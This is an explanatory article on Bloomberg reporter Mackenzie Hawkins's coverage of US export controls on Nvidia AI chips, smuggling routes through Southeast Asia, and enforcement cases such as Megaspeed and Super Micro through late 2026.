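# Mackenzie Hawkins's reporting on AI chip smuggling and export-control enforcement

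## Mackenzie Hawkins and the chip rules she reports on

Mackenzie Hawkins is a reporter at Bloomberg News who covers semiconductors and US industrial policy. Since 2024, much of her work has dealt with export controls, the US rules that ban the export of certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. The goods are mostly chips from Nvidia, the California company that designs most of the chips used to train and run large AI models. Since 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most powerful of these chips out of China. Hawkins and her colleagues have reported on how officials write the rules and how chips reach China despite them. They have also covered the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls and issues export licences.

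According to *Hawkins to cover semiconductors for Bloomberg* (Roush, 2024), Hawkins studied ethics, politics and economics at Yale, where she was editor in chief of the student newspaper, and covered Congress as a Bloomberg intern in 2021. She joined Bloomberg in 2022 to write about municipal bonds, later covered economic policy, and moved to the technology team in March 2024. She was already writing about chips by then. In August 2023, Fortune, which republishes Bloomberg stories, ran her piece on slow hiring at American chip firms, and it ran several more of her chip stories in the first weeks of 2024. One of these, written with Jane Lanhee Lee, was about a processor that Nvidia's rival AMD had weakened for the Chinese market but that the US government still considered too powerful.

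### How the stories are built

Many of Hawkins's stories on export controls rely on unnamed sources. In late 2025 Bloomberg reported that US officials were having early discussions about letting Nvidia sell a chip called the H200 to China, and attributed this to "people familiar with the matter"; Prowly, a database of journalists, lists the story under her name. President Trump announced such sales in December, so officials had been seriously considering the option the sources described. In May 2025 Hawkins, Jenny Leonard and Ben Bartenstein had reported that the US was considering letting the United Arab Emirates buy more than a million leading Nvidia chips, but the approvals that Bloomberg reported later that year were far smaller: several billion dollars' worth at first, then tens of thousands of chips for the Emirati firm G42 and the Saudi firm Humain. Accounts from unnamed officials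 are good evidence that a government is discussing something, but they don't reliably predict its decision. Readers also cannot tell what these sources hoped to gain by talking.

A draft rule is firmer evidence because there is a text, but agencies rewrite drafts. One of Hawkins's headlines at Fortune describes China chip curbs "that stop short of early proposals", and the draft on Malaysia and Thailand that Bloomberg reported in 2025 became law only in late 2026, as part of a broader rule. Company filings are stronger on money, since executives answer to securities regulators for what they sign. They establish what a company sold and whom it billed, but not where a chip is now. Physical evidence is stronger on the hardware itself. In 2025, Bloomberg reported that a research firm had taken apart Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. The teardown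 established who made the parts, but not who had supplied them or when.

Hawkins wrote nearly all of this work with co-authors. The bylines at Fortune list her with Leonard, Josh Xiao, Heesu Lee and Gao Yuan, among others, and often list "Bloomberg" as an author too. An outsider therefore cannot credit a particular finding to her alone.

Hawkins also comments in her own name. In a May 2025 post, she discussed the practice of making China policy through letters to individual companies, without taking a position on how strict the controls should be. BIS can write to a company to require a licence for sending a particular product to a particular destination. It does not normally publish these letters, so competitors and reporters learn of them only if the company discloses them or someone leaks them. This makes such policy unusually dependent on reporting like hers.

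### The rules, in order

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023. The controls are based mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The 2022 rule covered chips that had both a TPP of 4,800 or more and very fast links to other chips. In response, Nvidia released the A800 and H800, which had the same processing power as its banned models but slower links. The 2023 rule covered both chips because it dropped the test for links. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400 and fast memory that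 suits it to running models that have already been trained.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of technical means for policing AI chips, points out that the export controls rely on being able to check who is using a chip after its sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. Diversion here means sending goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared to the seller or the government.

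The Biden administration responded with the AI diffusion rule, which set worldwide limits on AI chip exports. BIS issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of president. Steptoe's *The diffusion rule is retired but AI remains in geopolitical crosshairs*, a law firm's commentary, describes it as an attempt to turn case-by-case licensing into a general system of tiers. Eighteen close allies would have had nearly free access, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have had none. Most of the world, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, would have faced caps on how much computing power each country could import. The caps mattered a good deal for enforcement because a country with limited imports has fewer chips to spare for resale.

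Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule before it came out, Fortune (2025) reported that January, citing the *New York Times*, and the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association complained of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". In March Hawkins and Leonard reported on the companies and governments then pressing the new administration to change the rule. Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) listed Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which Trump was about to visit, among the governments that wanted looser limits, while the AI company Anthropic had argued against leniency. On 13 May, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping it. Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rewrite AI Chip Curbs Reviled by Nvidia and US Allies* (2025) noted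 that deals with individual countries might replace the rule. This sequence fits well with the idea that lobbying decided the matter but does not prove it, since Trump's officials had their own reasons to discard a Biden policy.

BIS stopped enforcing the rule but did not formally repeal most of its provisions until November 2026. In the meantime, exporters could not be sure whether the parts that repeated older guidance still applied, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

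Policy on the H20 reversed faster. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip to China. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing six days later, along with an expected charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock and commitments it could no longer use. In July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. In August Trump said that the company would give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. BIS did not publish a general rule on the H20 during these months.

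Nvidia's H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory, and until December 2025 the US would not license it for China. That month Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the United States. The rule followed on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves applications from a "presumption of denial", under which BIS refuses by default, to case-by-case review if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, does not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

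The rules also cap shipments of each product to China at half the amount its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. The chips must also be shipped from the United States, so H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, have to go to the United States before they can legally be sent to China.

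By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved a combined 879,868 chips of this class from Nvidia and AMD for companies with Chinese ties, according to a House committee report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of what the two firms had asked for. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Beijing was now the obstacle, because it wanted Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips. In August it let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

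On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cited her figure alongside a Reuters report that some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because if Nvidia had sold all 600,000 in that quarter, it would have received only $4,000 for each, and an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Kessler's testimony in July makes large earlier shipments unlikely. Nvidia gave its figure on an earnings call, where a false number carries legal risk, so the Reuters count is more likely to be wrong, or to include chips that Nvidia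 had not yet booked as sales.

### What counts as smuggling in December 2026

Smuggling here means physically moving controlled chips into China in breach of US rules. After four years of changes to those rules, a chip's model alone no longer determines whether it is in China legally.

| Nvidia chip | US position on sales to China, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H20 | Licence needed since April 2025; BIS willing to grant it since July 2025 |
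| H100 and H200, shipped from the United States | Licence needed; BIS decides case by case. Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 |
| H100 and H200, shipped from any other country | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |
| Blackwell chips such as the B200 and B300 | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |

A Blackwell chip in a mainland data centre was therefore very probably shipped there in breach of the rules, but an H200 may be there legally. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each in 2026, under licences from the US and Chinese governments. Anyone who alleges that a particular H200 is contraband now has to show its route or its paperwork. This is hardly a difficulty for reports on shipments before 2026, because the US was then refusing licences for the chip.

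In June 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials worried Chinese companies had bought Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries. On 31 May, BIS had issued guidance confirming that a sale to any firm with a Chinese parent needs a licence, wherever the subsidiary is. Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a loophole, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). So even when it is clear that a subsidiary bought chips before June 2026, it may be unclear whether the purchase broke the rules.

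Remote access, in which a Chinese company uses chips in a data centre outside China, is not smuggling. From 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that renting out computing power is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. That changed on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP, roughly the computing power of 760 H200s. BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, although writing export controls is BIS's job.

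### How a diverted chip travels

Most of the cases Hawkins and her colleagues have covered follow a similar pattern. Nvidia sells chips to a server assembler, which typically mounts eight to a machine. Nvidia knows who the assembler is and, for a large order, usually knows the intended customer's name. Beyond that, it relies on what others tell it.

The assembler sells the servers to a reseller, which names a customer in a transit country, one that goods pass through on the way to their real destination. The paperwork describes the customer as a data centre operator, for example in Malaysia. The assembler can look up the company, ask for a signed statement of use, and even visit the building, but it cannot see what happens after delivery. The reseller may not know either, or it may have set up the customer itself. In a planned diversion, somebody at this stage knows that the declared use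 is false, and investigators spend most of their effort finding out who.

Until November 2026 this first leg was often legal in itself. An ordinary sale of AI chips to a buyer in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand needed no US licence if the buyer was not Chinese-owned and the seller did not know the chips would be sent on to China, so BIS had no application to review before the chips left. The November rule introduced a licence requirement for those three countries, Indonesia and Brazil, except for US-owned buyers.

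Next, workers may repack the servers or relabel them as another kind of computer, and a freight company takes them to Hong Kong or mainland China. The freight company knows two addresses and a description of the goods. Customs officers in the transit country see the same description, and they enforce their own country's law, which may not forbid the shipment. The Chinese buyer knows that it has the chips and roughly how much it paid above the list price. If it bought through a broker, it may never learn whose name was on the original order.

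US law addresses these gaps with a "knowledge" standard, which covers awareness that something is highly probable as well as certainty. A seller who deliberately ignores warning signs counts as knowing. BIS published a list of such signs for AI chips in May 2025, along with the checks it expects of companies, the law firm O'Melveny told its clients. The standard gives sellers an incentive to ask only enough questions to protect themselves. It also affects what evidence reaches reporters. Invoices and customs records can show that servers went to one address and later turned up at another, but convicting the seller requires messages or witnesses that show what it knew when it shipped them.

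## Singapore, Malaysia and US pressure on transit countries, from January 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1, a model about as good as the leading American ones. At the end of that month Bloomberg reported that US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had bought banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, suggested DeepSeek had evaded export controls to build R1 and promised a "very strong" response, according to Gao and Hawkins's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

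DeepSeek says it used Nvidia's A100 and H800 chips, which it bought before the US banned each of them. It could have trained R1 on those chips and still bought banned ones through a broker, so R1's quality is weak evidence about smuggling. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls, and that it had access to large numbers of H100s. Nvidia replied that its review had found only H800s, which DeepSeek had acquired lawfully. Neither side published its evidence.

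### The Singapore fraud case

On 26 February 2025 Singapore police and customs officers raided more than 20 sites and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three of them, two Singaporeans and a Chinese national, as Lim reported in *Singapore charges three with fraud* (2025). They accuse one man of lying to a server supplier and the other two of conspiring to commit fraud. The broadcaster CNA reported that the Chinese national had named a company called Luxuriate Your Life as the end user, a claim prosecutors say was false.

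K Shanmugam, then Singapore's law minister, gave more detail on 3 March, which Gao Yuan and Hawkins reported for Bloomberg. The servers came from the American assemblers Dell and Super Micro and went from Singapore to Malaysia. Shanmugam said they might contain Nvidia chips covered by US controls. He did not know whether they had stayed in Malaysia, and had asked the Malaysian and US governments for information.

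CNA linked the case to DeepSeek without disclosing how it knew, but Shanmugam did not make that link. He said that the investigation had begun with an anonymous tip, not a request from another country, and that it was not directly tied to US export controls. The charges are consistent with his account, since fraud is an offence under Singapore's own law. To prove it, prosecutors have to show that the men deceived a supplier about the customer. They do not have to show where the servers ended up, so even a conviction would leave open the question that most interested Washington.

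The charges also describe the server makers as victims of deception. But The Information, a technology news site, had reported in December 2024 that Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro to audit customers in Southeast Asia and verify that they still had the servers they had bought.

The transactions in the case were worth about $390 million, according to Fortune. The court adjourned it several times in 2025 while police continued to investigate. In November 2026, more than 20 months after the arrests, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said investigations into Nvidia chip fraud were still under way. By then the investigations involved Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities are also investigating. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reported that Teo said Singapore and the US had agreed to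 keep communicating about the matter.

### What Nvidia's Singapore revenue measures

Much of the suspicion of Singapore in early 2025 came from one line in Nvidia's accounts. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the company recorded $23.7 billion of revenue from Singapore, up from $2.3 billion two years earlier. This was about 18 per cent of its total revenue, from a city of six million people. (Gao and Hawkins gave the share as more than a fifth, which probably reflects a single quarter.)

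The figure is based on where Nvidia's customers are invoiced. A multinational company may buy chips through a Singapore office and have them delivered to data centres in several other countries. Nvidia has said that products billed to Singapore almost always go elsewhere, and that shipments to customers based there made up only 2 per cent of its revenue that year. A Singaporean official put the share of chips physically shipped to the country at less than 1 per cent. These estimates imply deliveries worth between $1 billion and $2.6 billion, a small fraction of the amount billed.

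The $23.7 billion therefore does not measure smuggling, and the low delivery figure does not rule out smuggling involving Singapore. Nvidia's accounts show its sale to a server assembler but not the reseller's later order, which is where the false statement is usually made. A reseller in Singapore can also have servers delivered to another country without their passing through Singapore's port. The fraud case concerns this kind of resale, and its $390 million would be hard to see in either of Nvidia's figures. Only records of individual servers can show how many were diverted.

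### Washington's demands on Malaysia

Malaysia's position is different because many of the chips do go there. Companies including Oracle have been building large data centres in the country, and investors have put nearly $100 billion into the sector since 2021. A big order from Malaysia is therefore plausible, which makes it good cover for diversion. For the same reason, the surge in chip imports that trade data showed in 2025 is not by itself evidence of smuggling.

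In March 2025 Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, told the *Financial Times* that the US wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, to be sure that servers reached the intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship". Zafrul said he had formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules for data centres. Malaysia had no record of each importer and no means of checking the servers after delivery, both of which this monitoring would need.

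The US was also trying to stop other countries from buying Chinese chips instead. On 13 May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced it was dropping the AI diffusion rule, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US export controls, though it later softened the wording. Six days after the warning, Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, announced that her country would deploy Ascend servers on a national scale, with 3,000 units in place by 2026. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, cited the news as a sign that Chinese AI technology was spreading abroad.

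The next day her office told Bloomberg it was retracting the remarks about Huawei, without giving a reason. Huawei said that it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any. The timing suggests that Malaysian officials feared the American reaction, but does not show that anyone in Washington asked for the retraction. The minister may also have announced a private company's plan as if it were the government's.

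### The draft rule and Malaysia's permits

On 4 July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule restricting shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand. Bloomberg Law published the story as *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025). It cited unnamed people who warned that the draft could still change. According to a summary in Malay Mail, exporters would need a licence to send AI chips to either country, but companies with headquarters in the US or in friendly countries could keep shipping without one for a few months after the rule's publication. Other exemptions would protect the supply chain, because many semiconductor firms package their chips in Southeast Asia.

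The department planned to formally repeal the AI diffusion rule at the same time. It would keep existing controls on China and on more than 40 other countries covered by a 2023 anti-smuggling measure. The draft did not address security at overseas data centres, though Lutnick had told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American operator ran the data centre.

Ten days later Malaysia introduced its own rule, which requires anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from the country to get a permit and notify the government at least 30 days before shipping them. Exporters must also report if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips will be misused, according to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). The ministry said it would not tolerate "illicit trading activities" in its jurisdiction.

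The permit rule gave Malaysia a legal basis for stopping shipments that had previously broken only American law. But it depends on exporters declaring what they are sending, and a smuggler who has relabelled servers as ordinary computers will not apply for a permit. Because the rule applies to chips leaving the country, it also gave the government no list of the companies importing them, which would matter a good deal in late 2026.

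### The November 2026 rule

The American draft did not become law that summer. BIS issued a rule more than a year later, on 16 November 2026. Its public announcement mentioned only remote access, but the rule also includes the licence requirement for individual countries. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes the rule's justification for the requirement, "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Morrison Foerster told clients that the requirement covers shipments within the five countries as well as to them. It took effect on 19 November, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

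| | Draft that Bloomberg reported, July 2025 | Rule in force since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Malaysia and Thailand | Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil |
| Relief for companies | No licence for a few months for firms based in the US or friendly countries | No licence for shipments to US-headquartered buyers, if the exporter reports them monthly |
| Supply chain | Exemptions for steps such as packaging | Keeps an existing licence exception for chip manufacturing |
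| Overseas data centres | No security conditions | Licence needed for large-scale service to Chinese companies |
| AI diffusion rule | Formal repeal | Formal repeal of most provisions |

Bloomberg's story was therefore right about the central measure and its pairing with the repeal, but the measure came 16 months later than readers would have expected if they took the story as a forecast. The relief changed most between the draft and the final rule. The draft would have given a temporary reprieve to companies from the US and friendly countries, while the final rule exempts only American buyers, with no such deadline. A Japanese or European operator in Malaysia now needs a licence for a shipment that an American competitor there can receive without one.

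The remote-access part applies worldwide. Exporters need a licence above its limit of 12 million TPP, which covers Chinese-owned companies and customers from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings, because linked data centres count together if they share resources and operate as a single unit. Importing chips for a permitted customer and later switching them to a Chinese one can itself require a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

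Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". That threat is necessary because a data centre already full of chips may not need another shipment for some time, so refusing licences for new chips would not immediately affect it.

The rule also contains statements about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "contestable", and companies have a reasonable defence. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that BIS reaffirmed in 2014 its view that renting out computing power is not an export. An operator that rented chips to a Chinese company in 2025 could have relied on that view.

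### Washington, Beijing and the transit countries

The US government says it wants to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries to get round the limits on physical shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it also wants to promote the adoption of American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial use. Governments as well as companies could face consequences. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and its possible responses include import restrictions, further licence requirements and additions to the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

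Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and US authorities (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then offered to help the US check how companies in Singapore use AI chips, and promised firm action against firms that use the country to evade export controls (Tham, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to follow up on arrangements to preserve "trusted access" to advanced American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). Singapore seems to want easier treatment in return for inspections.

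The Chinese government rejects the idea that US controls should bind companies in third countries. When BIS issued its warning about Huawei chips in May 2025, China's commerce ministry called it discriminatory and said that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped to, might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A data centre operator in Malaysia with customers or suppliers in both the US and China could be penalised by one country for complying with the other's rules.

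Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, responded to the November rule on 18 November by saying that data centres should comply and that his ministry would inform all 117 approved projects once the US had clarified the requirements. But he said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips in breach of US rules. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, in remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). US prosecutors had by then brought a case over shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore that they say were bound for China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). That case does not directly contradict Johari, because goods labelled for Malaysia may never have reached a data centre there. On 19 November a deputy minister said the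 government would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports with the help of customs, Alhadjri and Zain reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept US conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese companies from investing and making chips there. He said the US condition required chips made in Malaysia by American companies to go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The licence requirement for the five countries instead restricts the supply of advanced AI chips to buyers in Malaysia. Anwar was describing continuing negotiations, so he may have been referring to a different American demand.

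Johari told parliament the same day that Malaysia could not enforce the rule because it had no proper record of who was buying the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). He said he had asked Washington for a list of the buyers. Twenty months earlier, his predecessor had said the US wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment. Licence applications and the monthly reports on American buyers should now give BIS much of that list for new shipments, but they will not cover chips that arrived before November 2026.

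## How many banned chips have reached China: reporting since July 2025

In July 2025 Bloomberg asked BIS how many banned Nvidia chips it believed were in China, and the agency did not reply, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. Outside figures run from about 25,000 to as many as 1.6 million. Part of that gap comes from a difference in units, because the low figure counts chips and the high one counts H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, counts an older A100 as about a third of an H100-equivalent and a Blackwell B200 as about two and a half. A shipment of 10,000 chips could therefore be anywhere from 3,000 to 25,000 H100-equivalents.

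### The desert data centres

In July 2025, Andy Lin, Hawkins, Colum Murphy and James Mayger reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts. Their Bloomberg story, *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*, drew on investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, and the companies said they wanted H100s and H200s. The two chips have the same processing power, so the plan comes to about 115,000 H100-equivalents.

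According to the filings described in Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, the energy company Nyocor intended to install 625 servers with eight H100s each, starting with 250. About 70 per cent of the computing power was to go into a single compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang.

But these were plans, and the documents did not explain how the companies would get the chips, which the US was not licensing for China. The reporters wrote that they had found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so. A company risks little by writing "H100" in an application, and officials in Xinjiang were offering investors a 20 per cent discount on electricity, which may have encouraged ambitious proposals. By June 2025 at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had secured tenders for computing services, according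 to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Bloomberg confirmed that construction was under way in Yiwu, which is good evidence of spending but does not show which chips will be installed.

The reporters also spoke to more than a dozen people, including some who knew about US investigations and others who knew the Chinese black market. None of those familiar with the investigations had heard of the Xinjiang projects. They believed there were banned chips in China, but did not know of any network that could buy more than 100,000 and send them to one place. Two former senior Biden administration officials put the number of banned Nvidia chips in the country at about 25,000. One of them said this would fill only one medium-sized data centre and was not a cause for concern. Both had presumably lost access to government intelligence by January 2025, so their figure probably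 leaves out most of that year.

Nvidia told Bloomberg that data centres are too complex to build from smuggled goods, that it doesn't support or repair restricted products, and that using smuggled older chips makes no technical or commercial sense. This is a reasonable argument against the idea of an 80,000-chip compound, but it is much weaker for a few racks. The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. PC Gamer reported that some sellers offered to test racks to show that they would work as soon as the buyer plugged them in. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May that there was no evidence of diversion, but Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress a few weeks later that smuggling was happening.

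The Chinese government may have ended the desert plans itself. It later barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers*. One project in a north-western province that had planned to use Nvidia chips stopped before construction began. The ban probably covers the Yiwu compound, because the regional government backs it.

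### Megaspeed's 50,000 chips

In December 2025 Bloomberg published an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as an offshoot of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. It rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its customers include the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to Thairath Online. Bloomberg examined whether all the chips were still in those countries, since renting them out was not smuggling.

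Customs records from the two countries showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had visited the company's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, more than a third of the total. They would be worth $1.7 billion at the average import price. More than half of the imported chips were Blackwells. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of the missing chips were B200s, which makes them equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

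The gap could have innocent explanations. Chips that arrived after Nvidia's visits would be in the customs total but not in Nvidia's catalogue. Servers might have been in a warehouse or at a site Nvidia did not visit, and customs data could count a machine twice if it moved from Malaysia to Indonesia. Small errors of this kind seem unlikely to add up to 50,000 processors, but a single large delivery after the last visit could explain much of the difference.

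According to Crypto News Navigator, Nvidia responded that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, later traced Megaspeed's ownership through a web of companies and concluded that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

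Megaspeed issued its own denial on 23 December 2025, accusing Bloomberg of "incorrect insinuations" and threatening to sue, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The company said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months and confirmed there was no evidence of illicit transfers. However, inspectors can confirm only the chips they find, and the dispute is about chips that are not in Nvidia's catalogue.

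The New York Times questioned Megaspeed before Bloomberg did. In October 2025, its *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* described how Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, had joined Jensen Huang at a gathering of Nvidia customers in Taipei in June 2024, when her company was about to buy $2 billion worth of Nvidia technology. The reporters found two employees at Megaspeed's Singapore office. A nearly empty office is fairly normal for a company whose machines are in other countries, so the customs records Bloomberg used were more useful evidence.

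Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the investment firm Bain Capital, has since removed Megaspeed as a tenant, Tom's Hardware reported. Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left the company in August 2025.

The scandal led the US government to describe its inquiry publicly. According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, BIS agents and Singapore police interviewed Alice Huang and carried out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

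The two departments also disclosed that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, six months before Bloomberg's story. Nvidia was still telling reporters in November 2026 that the diversion claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". Both can be true if Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed as a precaution, but the company had evidently been less comfortable with this customer than its public statements suggested.

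On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption that it will refuse them licences. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) noted that the rule does not state that any diversion took place, and that prosecutors had not announced charges against Megaspeed. One of the other six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing's wording would stop sales of chips made outside the United States. BIS rejected that reading.

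Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the lawyers can match 136,000 serial numbers to machines in racks and let an outsider check them, the smuggling allegation will be very hard to sustain.

### What prosecutors allege

In the largest criminal case, US prosecutors accuse Super Micro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China through a front company. The authorities have indicted several employees and arrested an executive.

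The $2.5 billion is what Super Micro sold to the front company, though news stories often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. The indictment gives a value for arrivals in China only for April and May 2025, when servers worth $510 million got there. Prosecutors also allege that "most" of the front company's servers went to China, which would mean more than $1.25 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips (141,000 H100-equivalents), half of them B200s. If the $510 million bought the same mix, it paid for about 16,000 chips (29,000 H100-equivalents). The front company does not appear to be Megaspeed, so adding the two cases together should not double-count chips.

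The people Bloomberg interviewed for the desert story in July 2025 did not know of a network that could obtain 100,000 chips. But if the prosecutors in this case are right, a network that could obtain tens of thousands was already operating. It supplied brokers, though, and nothing in the charges connects it with Xinjiang.

Other cases are much smaller:

- Hao Global, a company in Texas, accepted in a plea deal that 1,776 of its H100s had probably reached China. BIS agents stopped a later order in Atlanta. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, then switched to warehouses near New York, where workers relabelled the chips with a false company name, according to investigators quoted by The Wire China.
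- In November 2025 prosecutors charged four men with using a fake property business in Tampa, Florida, to send hundreds of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025). Epoch AI counts 400 A100s in this case, worth only 126 H100-equivalents.
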